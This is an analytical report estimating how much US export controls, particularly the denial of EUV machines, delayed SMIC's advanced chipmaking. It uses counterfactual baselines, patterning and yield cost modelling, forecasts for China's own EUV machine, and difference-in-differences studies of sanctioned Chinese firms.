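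If SMIC had given up too, it would have had no 7nm process in late 2026, and its lag at that node would have been at least 8.5 years. Its actual lag was 3.25 years, so under this assumption the controls would have narrowed the gap by more than five years. At 5nm, the controls would have had no effect so far if N+3 doesn't count, because SMIC would not have reached the node with or without them.

SMIC resembled the companies that gave up in some ways. It had only 5.1% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2019, and Shilov notes that each new process costs more to develop, so a foundry needs ever larger volumes to pay for it. But GlobalFoundries and UMC chose to stop, while SMIC had Chinese state funding, which AnandTech judged in early 2019 to be enough to develop both 10nm and 7nm. SMIC's managers were also still preparing for 5nm in late 2020, if Liang's letter is genuine. SMIC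 would therefore probably not have given up 7nm without the controls.

The surviving competitors, Samsung and Intel, also lagged TSMC. SemiMedia reported in 2019 that Samsung expected to mass-produce 7nm chips with EUV in January 2020, 1.75 years after TSMC's first 7nm chips, and 5nm chips in 2021. Intel, once the industry's leader, had postponed its 10nm process. It later planned to introduce 7nm chips in late 2022 or early 2023, when TSMC expected to be making 3nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech*. If Intel's 7nm counts as 5nm-class, that plan put Intel about two and a half years behind TSMC. If SMIC would have matched Intel's lag without controls, the estimated effect of the controls is about +3 years at N+3.

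These figures are plans, and chipmakers' plans slip. Samsung and Intel were also much stronger than SMIC, so a baseline drawn from them is demanding. UMC may be a better guide to ordinary delays. In 2012 low yields delayed its 28nm process, and it became cautious about its target of getting 5% of revenue from the process by the end of the year, DV Hardware reported. TSMC expected 28nm to bring in more than 20% of its revenue in the fourth quarter.

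The two constant lags are probably the most defensible baselines. They put the effect at 5nm at between +1.5 and +2.25 years if N+3 counts, and at least a year more if it doesn't. They assume neither a lasting acceleration nor a sudden loss of state support, but they do assume that SMIC would have handled EUV about as well as it handled earlier steps. Intel's delays show that access to every tool does not guarantee this.

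### Why a weighted blend does not settle it

Instead of choosing one comparison company, economists often use a method called synthetic control. They build a stand-in for the treated case from a weighted blend of untreated ones, choosing weights that make the blend match the treated case before the policy began. Here the stand-in's lag would be

synthetic lag = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

where L is each untreated company's lag behind TSMC and the weights w are zero or more and add up to one. The synthetic lag then serves as the lag in the counterfactual.

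In an invented example, company A trails TSMC by two years before the controls and company B trails by six. Their average gap is four years, the same as SMIC's at the time. If A then trails by one year at 5nm and B by nine, the average gap becomes five years. SMIC trailed by 5.5 years at N+3, so the estimated effect of the controls would be half a year.

This method is hard to apply to real chipmakers because GlobalFoundries and UMC never reached 5nm, so a blend that includes either one has no 5nm lag to measure. Dropping them leaves only Samsung and Intel, which were never much like SMIC. An analyst could instead use an outcome that every company has, such as the transistor density of its best process in each year. But the analyst would still have to choose weights for four companies by matching only two earlier nodes, and many sets of weights could fit equally well while giving different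 estimates at 5nm. Adding older nodes would help, but those data come from a period when many more companies were competing.

An analyst would also struggle to rule out chance. The usual test is to repeat the estimate for each untreated company as if it had been treated, then check whether the effect for the company that was actually treated is unusually large. With SMIC and four comparison companies, SMIC would show the largest effect by chance one time in five. Reducing that to the conventional one in twenty would take at least 19 comparison companies.

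It is also unclear when to start counting the effects of the controls. From 2018, the dispute over SMIC's EUV machine gave Chinese companies reason to stockpile tools and look for substitutes before the published rules reached them. Starting in 2018 keeps these responses out of the baseline, but also excludes the 14nm result from it.

The controls also affected the comparison companies, so even the progress of TSMC, which defines the frontier, doesn't fully show how a chipmaker would have advanced without them. Ahmad and Wagner describe Huawei as one of TSMC's largest customers before the controls, the only one to use its first EUV process and among the first to use its 5nm process. TSMC lost that business in 2020, while TSMC's rivals could gain orders that Chinese foundries lost.

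Several other shocks occurred in the same years. The pandemic disrupted production and changed what people bought. By 2021 both the newest and the older nodes were in short supply, according to an analysis quoted on the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The shortage made older chips more profitable and gave companies less reason to pursue newer ones, especially companies such as UMC and SMIC that made most of their money from older nodes. The AI boom then increased demand for the most advanced chips, just as the October 2022 rules took effect. TSMC might have pulled further ahead of everyone else in those years even without controls.

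### What people expected before October 2022

Forecasts made before a policy provide a baseline that is free of hindsight. They are useful only if they state their assumptions about export controls, and most forecasts for SMIC do not.

At the start of 2019, SMIC planned to rely on its EUV machine to develop 7nm chips and eventually mass-produce them, AnandTech reported. SMIC was making 7nm chips by July 2021 without the machine, so it would have been wrong to infer from its roadmap that denying EUV would stop its 7nm production. The same roadmap scheduled 14nm production for the first half of 2019, and AnandTech's *SMIC* (2019) noted in August that the company was slightly behind schedule.

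Liang's letter made a more specific prediction. Besides giving April 2021 as the date for 7nm risk production, Liang wrote that SMIC was working on the eight hardest technologies for 5nm and 3nm but could start full development only once an EUV machine arrived. SMIC was still looking into the letter when Fortune's *Shares of China’s chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020) appeared. Later events were consistent with both the 7nm date and the need for EUV. SMIC's 2020 annual report said that its second-generation process had entered risk production, according to Wccftech's *SMIC Bought Disgruntled Chief $3 Million Housing Unit Before His Protest* (2021). SMIC then needed more than four years to get from the mining chip to N+3. This supports a positive effect at 5nm, but its size can't be estimated from the letter, which set no date for 5nm with EUV.

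In April 2021, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, put mainland China's chip industry five years behind, according to SCMP's *TSMC founder Morris Chang says China’s semiconductor industry still five years behind* (2021). A constant five-year lag would have brought SMIC to 7nm in the second quarter of 2023 and to 5nm in the second quarter of 2025. The Kirin 9000s arrived about six months after the first date, and the Kirin 9030 about six months after the second. If both chips count as reaching those nodes, the lag barely changed after Chang's estimate. But his five years may already include the effect of the earlier controls, so his estimate can serve as a baseline only for the later rules.

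In September 2022, weeks before the October rules, Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher argued in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* that further controls might do little damage to Chinese companies' ability to innovate. They cited SMIC's jump from 14nm to 7nm on tools designed for 14nm and above. Huawei's 2023 phone chip supported their argument at 7nm, but SMIC made slower progress after that. CSIS reported that Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, predicted in October 2023 that SMIC should be able to reach 5nm on the same equipment. According to the density measurements, SMIC was only part of the way from 7nm to 5nm two years later.

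Forecasts of spending are harder to use because companies can respond to a control before it starts. Rhodium Group's *Appendix 1* used figures from SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, to estimate spending on chipmaking tools in China at $24.3 billion in 2021, $21.6 billion in 2022 and $15.4 billion in 2023. CSIS found that Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling Dutch and Japanese machines in 2023, so some of any spending above that year's estimate would have been on later orders placed early, rather than a sign that the controls had strengthened China's industry.

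## Engineering evidence: missing EUV machines and the slow 5nm-class ramp

Launch dates show that SMIC took more than four years to get from its first 7nm chip to N+3, but not why. Engineers can look for the cause by cutting the chips open to see how SMIC printed each layer and how much harder that was than using EUV. This is the strongest evidence that the controls delayed China, because it connects the lack of EUV machines to extra work, higher costs and fewer chips. Estimating the delay in years is less certain, because it depends on what SMIC would have done with EUV machines.

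### Printing lines too fine for one exposure

Engineers call the distance from one line to the next the pitch. An immersion DUV machine can print a pitch of about 80nm in one exposure. To get below that, fabs often use self-aligned double patterning, a form of multi-patterning with four steps:

1. The machine prints lines at a pitch of 80nm.
2. The fab coats the lines with a thin film, then etches it back until it remains only on their sides.
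3. The fab removes the original lines. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the pitch is now 40nm.
4. The machine makes further exposures to cut the walls wherever the circuit needs a gap.

Doing steps 2 and 3 twice gives a pitch of 20nm and is called quadruple patterning. Each round can leave the walls slightly uneven, and each cut has to land in the right place. ASML's best immersion machines align one exposure with another to within 2.5nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). An error of that size hardly matters at a pitch of 80nm, but it is a thirteenth of the 32.5nm pitch that Ahmad and Wagner measured in the Kirin 9030's finest wiring.

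SMIC appears to have used quadruple patterning for the lowest wiring layer of N+3. The next two wiring layers have pitches of 38nm and 40nm, close to the limit of double patterning. TSMC's N6 process packs transistors almost as densely as N+3, but its lowest wiring layer has a pitch of about 40nm and needs only double patterning. SMIC also saved space through design, for example by placing contacts directly over the transistors, which TSMC did not do at N6.

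Ahmad and Wagner present this comparison as a way to see the effect of export controls, since SMIC faced them and TSMC could buy any machine. The comparison clearly shows how much extra patterning SMIC needs. But TSMC was years ahead before the controls and would probably have had the easier process without them, so the controls don't account for the whole difference.

### From extra steps to a more expensive chip

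A modern 7nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. A fab without EUV has to double or quadruple the exposures for about a dozen of the most critical layers. If, for example, it doubles the exposures for six layers and quadruples them for another six, those 12 layers take 36 exposures instead of 12, and the total rises from 80 to 104.

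A common approximation for the effect on yield is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. As an example, assume that a fab with EUV has 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre and that each of the 24 extra exposures, with its associated steps, adds 0.01. The fab without EUV then has 0.34. Assume also that a wafer costs $10,000 with EUV and 45% more without it, the middle of a range that AEI cites for SMIC's 5nm process. The phone chip in the table is 1.4 square centimetres, about the size of the Kirin 9030, and the AI chip is an assumed 6 square centimetres.

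| Chip and process | Chips per wafer | Yield | Working chips per wafer | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip with EUV | 449 | 87% | 390 | about $26 |
| Phone chip without EUV | 449 | 62% | 279 | about $52 |
| AI chip with EUV | 90 | 55% | 49 | about $200 |
| AI chip without EUV | 90 | 13% | 12 | about $1,240 |

Losing EUV doubles the cost of the phone chip but makes the AI chip six times as expensive, because the AI chip is larger and so more likely to contain a defect. An extra $26 hardly matters in a flagship phone that sells for nearly $900, so Huawei could sell such phones even if SMIC's process were uneconomical for most other products. The penalty for AI chips is smaller in practice, because companies can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest. It would also shrink as SMIC gained experience. If SMIC halved the defects from each extra exposure, the AI chip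 would cost three times as much as with EUV instead of six.

The extra exposures also take machine time. AEI estimates that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. At 1.75 times, the same fleet of immersion machines would process 57% as many wafers. With the yields in the table, it would produce 41% as many working phone chips and 14% as many working AI chips.

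### What the Kirin 9030 can do

N+3 matches N6 on density, but phone makers also care about speed and battery life. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core does about as much per clock cycle as an Arm design from 2021. Apple's M1 chip, from 2020, is 57% faster at about the same power. One of Apple's newer low-power cores is 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per unit of energy.

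SMIC's lack of EUV machines explains only part of this 57% gap. The M1 does 35% more work per clock cycle, mainly because Apple designed a better core, although a denser process also gave it more transistors to use. Its clock speed is only about 16% higher at similar power, which comes closer to measuring the manufacturing gap.

SMIC also offers chip designers fewer options than TSMC. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of standard cell, the basic building block of a chip's layout, in the Kirin 9030. TSMC's N6 customers can choose between compact cells and larger, faster ones. They think SMIC's smaller customer base and weaker Chinese design software explain the difference. More customers would probably do as much to close this gap as better machines.

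### Yields and capacity

SMIC does not publish its yields, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will keep yields and capacity hard to assess. AEI repeats an estimate that yields on SMIC's 5nm process are as low as 20%. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* gives a more optimistic assessment of the older N+2 process, citing SMIC's "good yield" as part of the reason the Kirin 9000s performed so well.

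These estimates are closer than they look. Under the formula above, a process that yields 20% on a 6-square-centimetre AI chip would yield about 69% on a phone chip the size of the Kirin 9030, so a yield figure means little without the chip's size. AEI also cites an estimate that SMIC's 5nm process is 40–50% more expensive than TSMC's, which must refer to the cost per wafer. If SMIC's yield were 20% and TSMC's 80%, each working chip would cost SMIC four times as much even if the wafers cost the same.

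Capacity is just as uncertain. AEI calculates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 and that these could support several million 7nm-class wafers a year. At 104 exposures per wafer, its figures imply about two million. But that would require running the machines nonstop and using none of them for older chips, so actual output must be far lower. AEI puts China's output at 1–2% of the American-led chip industry's capacity.

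Huawei is aiming for 1.6 million AI processor dies (individual pieces of silicon) in 2026, according to AEI. Even at the 12 working chips per wafer in the example, that would take about 137,000 wafers, or 7% of the theoretical maximum. A shortage of immersion machines is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on advanced output, and low yields and shortages of other equipment are more likely. Immersion machines could become the main limit if ASML stopped servicing them, because they need specialised maintenance about every six months.

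Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, on the government's orders. That could add capacity, but Hua Hong would have to go through its own ramp. According to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026), SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng has acknowledged that multi-patterning takes longer and costs much more, which makes it better suited to specialised batches than to high-volume consumer chips. SMIC has clearly produced a working chip at N+3, but the evidence that it can make such chips economically in high volume is much weaker.

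### Would SMIC have become second to TSMC?

In a July 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, Chris Miller describes a scenario in which SMIC receives the 2019 EUV delivery, buys many more machines, gets extra state support, and ends up far outproducing every company except TSMC in advanced AI chips. This is a much stronger claim than that EUV would have made SMIC's chips cheaper.

ASML's 2018 licence makes the first delivery almost certain, but one machine is mainly useful for development. A machine that exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time can support only about 5,000 wafers a month if the process uses EUV for ten layers. Thirty machines could support 150,000 and would have cost about $4.5 billion at the 2018 price. ASML initially sold only tens of EUV machines a year, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). SMIC would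 have had to compete for them with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which had all helped fund EUV development.

SMIC would then have needed ASML's help to install the machines and keep them running. With no controls at all, ASML would have provided that help as an ordinary commercial service. If governments had lifted only the EUV block, SMIC might have had just three years of full support before the October 2022 rules limited it, because ASML's light sources come from Cymer, its subsidiary in California.

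SMIC would also have needed time to learn to use the machines. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and TMSC began commercial production with them in 2019, 13 years later. Judging by their plans, the interval was similar for Samsung and more than 16 years for Intel. SMIC would have needed far less time, because ASML had spent most of those years getting the machine to work.

A better estimate starts from SMIC's own progress. SMIC was only at 14nm in December 2019, according to CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019). Its first 7nm chip came in the third quarter of 2021. If EUV had then let SMIC move from 7nm to 5nm in two years, as TSMC did, it would have reached 5nm in the third quarter of 2023, which is about the earliest plausible date.

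That is 2.25 years before the Kirin 9030. Holding SMIC's lag at its 7nm value gives the same result, but the two estimates don't independently support each other because both assume that SMIC would have kept pace with TSMC. SMIC could also have been slower than TSMC. Intel could buy the same machines and still planned to start using them more than three years after TSMC. With a three-year delay, SMIC would have reached 5nm in the third quarter of 2026, after N+3 was in phones. In that case, if N+3 counts as 5nm-class, the missing machines would not have delayed SMIC, though its chips would still be more expensive than with EUV.

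Miller's argument is weakest on customers. Without any controls, Huawei would have had little commercial reason to move its best chips from TSMC to SMIC, and Chinese AI companies could have bought Nvidia's best processors. SMIC would have gained Huawei's orders more easily if the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC but left SMIC free to buy EUV machines, though that is a different counterfactual from having no controls. Beijing could also have pressed Huawei to buy Chinese chips, but they would have been worse.

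State money was less of an obstacle, since China could have afforded $4.5 billion for EUV machines as a national priority. Miller expects the first purchases would have led the government to spend more. But some of the actual increase in spending was a response to the controls. The third phase of China's national chip fund, worth about $48 billion and partly meant for lithography, came after the October 2022 rules.

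Miller's argument that a larger SMIC would have discouraged rivals from investing has a precedent in older types of chips, where Chinese producers have driven down profits. But the competition would probably have hurt Samsung and Intel more than TSMC. Since the lag compares SMIC with TSMC, weaker investment by Samsung and Intel could have made SMIC the second-largest producer by volume while still leaving it three years behind.

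The evidence for a delay is therefore stronger than the evidence for Miller's full scenario. Without the controls, SMIC would very likely have had an easier process and cheaper chips by the mid-2020s. To outproduce Samsung and Intel, it would have needed customers it did not have and machines it had not yet ordered.

### Getting further without EUV

SMIC still has room to improve without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, would need quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer to match TSMC's 5nm density. The process after that could approach the density of one version of Intel's newest process, 18A, by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. They expect each step to be more expensive and difficult than the last.

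If N+4 followed N+3 after two years, as N+3 followed N+2, it would arrive in late 2027, 7.5 years after TSMC's 5nm. A lag of 3.25 to 4 years without the controls would then imply an effect of +3.5 to +4.25 years. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer than N+3 did, which would make the effect larger. SMIC would have reached 5nm density without EUV, but years later than it would have without the controls.

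Xie argues that the node matters less than the performance of the finished system, which companies can also improve by stacking chips and shortening the connections between them. Huawei calls its version of this LogicFolding. The first chip to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared on 7 September 2026. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, reports Huawei's claim that the chip raised flagship phone performance by 42%. TechSoda reports that Huawei also claims 55% higher transistor density and 41% better power efficiency without a new node.

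LogicFolding is supposed to split a single block of logic across several layers. But Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, reports that a teardown found mostly memory cache and input-output circuits on the lower of the Kirin 9050 Pro's two dies. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, likens the chip's design to one AMD uses to stack cache. The first LogicFolding chip may therefore split less logic across layers than the name suggests.

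Huawei put the new stacked chip only in the most expensive of the three main Mate 90 phones, which went on sale in October. The cheapest still uses the Kirin 9030, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026). This may mean that supply of the new chip is limited, but phone makers often keep their best chip for their most expensive model anyway.

Stacking also doesn't reduce the amount of silicon SMIC has to make. At the densities Ahmad and Wagner give, matching the transistor count of a chip with TSMC's 5nm density takes about a fifth more N+3 silicon, whether or not SMIC stacks it. Huawei's density targets can obscure this because they count all the transistors in a stack but only the area it covers. Foreign companies can stack chips too. Using the same method, Ahmad and Wagner estimate that an AMD accelerator due in 2026 will have 460 million transistors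 per square millimetre, compared with Huawei's target of 295 million for 2031.

Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, disagrees with Xie. In July 2026 it said that advanced packaging can improve a chip's performance but cannot fully replace the advantages of EUV (Kuo, 2026, *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check*). Both have an interest in the answer, since Zeiss profits from EUV and Xie helped found SMIC. The density figures support Zeiss's view on manufacturing, but Xie has a stronger case on finished phones, where good design can hide part of the gap.

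### China's own EUV machine

How long the lack of EUV machines holds China back depends mainly on when it can build its own. A government-run project in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. Reuters found that the prototype could generate EUV light. Beijing wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. As of August 2026, it had not yet exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* reported that the team has used parts from old machines, bought other parts through middlemen, and is struggling to copy Zeiss's mirrors.

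The light source is another obstacle, because a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype in October 2026. A team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production sources deliver about 600. If wafer output rises in proportion to power, a machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour at 600 watts would expose 33 at 100 watts and five at 15 watts.

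Langdao Silex says that 90% of its components are Chinese and that it can commercialise the source in three to five years. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that experts in South Korea doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said he had not yet heard of anyone using an older Chinese lithography machine, announced years earlier, in mass production.

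UBS analysts reached a similar conclusion from patents on light sources and lasers. They put China roughly where ASML was in 2004, fifteen years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. But patents may understate a secret project's progress, because applying for a patent makes the invention public.

Low and colleagues based their forecast on how long ASML took to develop EUV machines. One of their estimates counts 12 to 14 years from China's 2025 prototype, which puts large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2039.

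| Forecast or target | Date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2028 | Working chips from the prototype |
| People close to the project | 2030 | Working chips from the prototype |
| Langdao Silex | 2029–2031 | Commercial light source |
| Low and colleagues | 2037–2039 | Large-scale commercial chipmaking |
| UBS analysts | after 2036 | Viable alternative to ASML's EUV machine |

The dates do not necessarily conflict, because they refer to different milestones. China could make a working chip on its prototype in 2030 and still need most of the 2030s to make the machine reliable and fast enough for a fab. ASML needed 13 years to go from shipping its first EUV machines to commercial production.

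China could develop EUV machines faster than ASML did. Its engineers know which approach worked, so they can skip dead ends such as ASML's early attempts to make EUV light from xenon. They can also learn from former ASML employees and draw on far more state money. Low and colleagues add that AI could speed up software and simulation, though they are very unsure by how much. But China's suppliers have less experience than ASML's. Even for the main types of DUV lithography, Chinese companies make less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings that the country's fabs use, and they have barely started on coatings for EUV. Chinese fabs have also been reluctant to risk production on domestic lithography machines.

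CSIS warns against assuming that China has to follow ASML's path. Researchers at Tsinghua University, for example, are trying to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator. But Tom's Hardware reports that their design is still an academic project and would need a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference. The accelerator could eventually produce enough EUV power, but a fab would still need the mirrors, coatings and years of testing.

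If SMIC could have started volume production with imported EUV machines in 2023, it would have been four years behind TSMC in using them. If China started commercial production with its own machines in 2030, much earlier than most outside forecasts, the lag would be 11 years, so the controls would have added seven years. If it started in 2038, they would have added 15. These figures are much larger than the roughly two years at N+3 because they measure the ability to use EUV. SMIC could reach 5nm density without EUV, but it will find it harder to do without at each later node.

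## Natural experiments on Chinese firms hit by export controls

No one can observe how SMIC would have done with EUV machines, so any estimate depends on assumptions about how well it would have used them. Economists can avoid some of these assumptions by studying hundreds or thousands of Chinese firms, because export controls hit some firms and spared others. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the spared firms show how the affected firms would have done without the controls. Economists call this a natural experiment.

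The results conflict. Liu and colleagues found that research and patenting increased after the 2007 rule. Firms on the Entity List lost much of their revenue, but studies differ on whether they filed more or fewer patents. Differences between the rules, the firms and the kinds of patent explain much of the conflict. Estimating the lag in chipmaking from any of these results is harder than explaining why they conflict.

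### Difference-in-differences

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose, for example, that sanctioned firms averaged 20 patents a year before they were added to the Entity List and 26 afterwards, while similar unlisted firms went from 18 to 28.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned firms | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Unsanctioned firms | 18 | 28 | +10 |

effect of sanctions = (26 − 20) − (28 − 18) = −4

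The sanctioned firms filed more patents than before, but four fewer than if their filings had grown as much as the other firms' did. Looking only at the sanctioned firms would give an estimate of +6, and comparing the two groups only afterwards would give −2. Subtracting the other firms' change from the sanctioned firms' change gives −4, which removes both the groups' initial difference and anything that affected them equally.

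The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the controls, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can't test it directly, so they check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. That check can miss a difference that would have appeared later, since American officials may sanction a company because they expect it to advance quickly. If the sanctioned firms in the example would have added 14 patents instead of 10, the sanctions reduced their patents by eight rather than four.

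Researchers often use matching to make the groups more alike. They estimate each firm's chance of being put on the list from characteristics such as its size, productivity and earlier patents. Then they compare each sanctioned firm with an unsanctioned one that had a similar chance. Matching accounts only for characteristics in the data, and it works badly for exceptional companies such as Huawei, which no unsanctioned Chinese company closely resembles.

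The US also added firms to the list in different years, which economists call staggered treatment. Suppose company A was added in 2019 and its patent filings have fallen by five every year since. Company B was added in 2021, and its filings fell by five that year. If an analyst compares B with A in 2021, both show the same drop, so the sanctions appear to have had no effect. Older statistical methods make some such comparisons automatically. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna developed a newer method that compares sanctioned firms only with firms that had not yet been added or never were.

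### The 2007 rule

The cleanest comparison comes from a June 2007 rule that required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods would have a military use in China. The July 2006 draft covered 77 product codes. After public objections, officials reviewed how useful each product was to the military, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 codes and controlled the other 59, which included some semiconductors.

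Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported any of the controlled goods before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Their main estimates cover the years up to 2013.

| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
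| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

These figures show both denial and substitution. Firms could only partly replace the lost goods from other countries, and their sales fell slightly, but they did more research. Their patents on unrelated topics also rose by 41.6%, so they were not only looking for replacements. Firms remained more likely to file patents for at least six years.

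The evidence for an increase in patents is stronger than the evidence for an increase in research spending. When Liu and colleagues matched firms one to one, the patent results held, but the research spending result was no longer statistically significant. They also combined difference-in-differences with synthetic control, using a smaller sample. The estimates were similar in size, but several, including the one for total patents, were no longer significant.

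The way officials chose the products could also bias the estimate. They gave most weight to military usefulness, so importers of the controlled goods probably had closer ties to China's defence industries than importers of the dropped ones. China's military budget was growing at the time. If the government also gave those industries more research money after 2007, some of the extra patents would have appeared without the rule. The two groups had similar trends in patents before 2007, but government funding could still have changed afterwards.

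Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also increased their patenting of the controlled technologies, by 361%, while their other patents did not rise significantly. One would expect this if customers who had lost American goods turned to domestic suppliers. But the percentage is large mainly because the suppliers had so few related patents to begin with. The average supplier went from about 0.02 a year to 0.09, so the 1,321 suppliers in the affected group together filed only about 90 more a year.

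The supplier result also depends on Liu and colleagues' assumption that suppliers had served the same customers since before 2007. They identified these suppliers from tax invoices, which were available only from 2014. Some suppliers may have won those customers later because they had developed better products. The study would then count their earlier innovation as a response to the rule and overstate the rule's effect.

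### What happened to firms on the Entity List

Entity listing is usually harsher than the 2007 rule because it can cut a company off from almost all American goods and technology. In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found 182 sanctioned Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database. Their main estimate uses firms added to the list between 2013 and 2019, each compared with a firm in the same sector that had a similar patent record.

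Cao and colleagues estimate from the comparison that sanctioned firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than they would have otherwise. The fall was 14.0% after adjusting for patent quality, measured by how often later patents cited each one. High-tech patents fell further from the second year after a firm was added to the list.

The decline came mainly from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Sanctioned firms without such partners did not file fewer patents, and by some measures they filed more. Sanctioned firms also worked less with Americans after they were listed. This suggests that losing access to people and their knowledge reduced patenting more than losing access to goods. However, firms with American partners may also have relied more on American goods, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects. In a revised version, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025)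 kept both estimates of the decline but attributed it "primarily" to firms with American partners, rather than entirely as in the earlier version.

Firms with large patent portfolios lost less, as did firms in sectors where China was closer to the American frontier. If the same pattern holds within chipmaking, companies working on the most advanced processes would be more vulnerable than the average firm, because China is still years behind in those processes.

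Financial data show a much larger fall. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimated that being added to the list cut a firm's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its total assets by 36%. They found no significant effect on profits or on the ratios that indicate whether a firm can pay its debts. The three economists work at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government.

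These losses grew over time. Revenue was down 35% after one year and 82% after five, while employment was down 17% after one year and 64% after five. This is evidence against a quick recovery, but the five-year figures come only from firms listed before 2020. Firms listed later may have suffered less or had more time to prepare.

The sample leaves out most sanctioned firms. Albertson and colleagues started with 1,227 Chinese entries on the list and found some financial data for 660, but only 149 had enough. A firm needed at least three years of data after joining the list, so firms that collapsed quickly are missing, which makes the average harm look too small. The harm could also look too large if a sanctioned company moved its business to a new, unlisted company, because its recorded revenue would fall even though the same engineers carried on with the same work. Albertson and colleagues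 could not observe such moves.

Revenue is also an indirect measure of technical progress. For example, customers might avoid a sanctioned company because they see it as risky, even if its products are as good as before.

### Studies that found more research

Several studies of publicly traded companies found that sanctions increased innovation. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied Chinese companies from 2017 to 2022 and found that being added to the list raised patent applications and research investment. The increase was concentrated in firms that faced stronger competition and higher costs.

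Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, review three other studies with positive results. Shen and colleagues (2024) studied high-tech firms from 2007 to 2020 and found that sanctioned firms innovated more. Anwar and colleagues (2024) found the same using data from 1997 to 2021. Hu and colleagues (2024) found that sanctioned firms spent more on research relative to their assets, but that sanctions had little or no effect on how many patents they filed.

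Hayakawa and Yang argue that some of the apparent increase in research isn't real, because researchers often measure research spending as a share of a firm's assets, which also rises when assets shrink. If a firm spends 6 million yuan on research and its assets fall from 100 million to 94 million, the ratio rises from 6% to about 6.4% without any extra research. In their data for 2015–2022, Hayakawa and Yang found that sanctions cut assets by about 6% but did not significantly change research spending.

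This can explain only part of the disagreement. Shrinking assets could slightly raise the ratio, but they can't increase the number of patents. The fall in assets was also no longer significant when Hayakawa and Yang used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. And they followed firms for only one year after the year of listing, which may be too short for a company to change its research plans. The journal version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), uses data from the same years.

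Their results suggest how firms kept their research going. Government subsidies to sanctioned firms rose by about 23%, mainly for firms whose suppliers faced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence. Firms whose suppliers could still get licences case by case built up larger inventories instead. Subsidies add to the substitution effect, while stockpiling only delays the denial effect.

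*Trading Quality for Quantity* (2025) reports that, among publicly traded manufacturers between 2015 and 2023, sanctioned firms filed more patents but of lower quality, judged by how often the patents won fast-track approval. The study attributes this to the loss of foreign knowledge and components, which led firms to draw on a narrower range of ideas even as they spent more on research.

### Why the results disagree

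| Study | Firms affected by the controls | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007 | More research and patents |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms that joined the Entity List in 2013–2019 | Fewer patents, with lower quality |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 Entity List firms, public and private | Much lower revenue, employment and assets |
| Zhang and colleagues | Publicly traded Entity List firms, 2017–2022 | More research and patents |
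| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded Entity List firms, 2015–2022 | No clear change in research spending |
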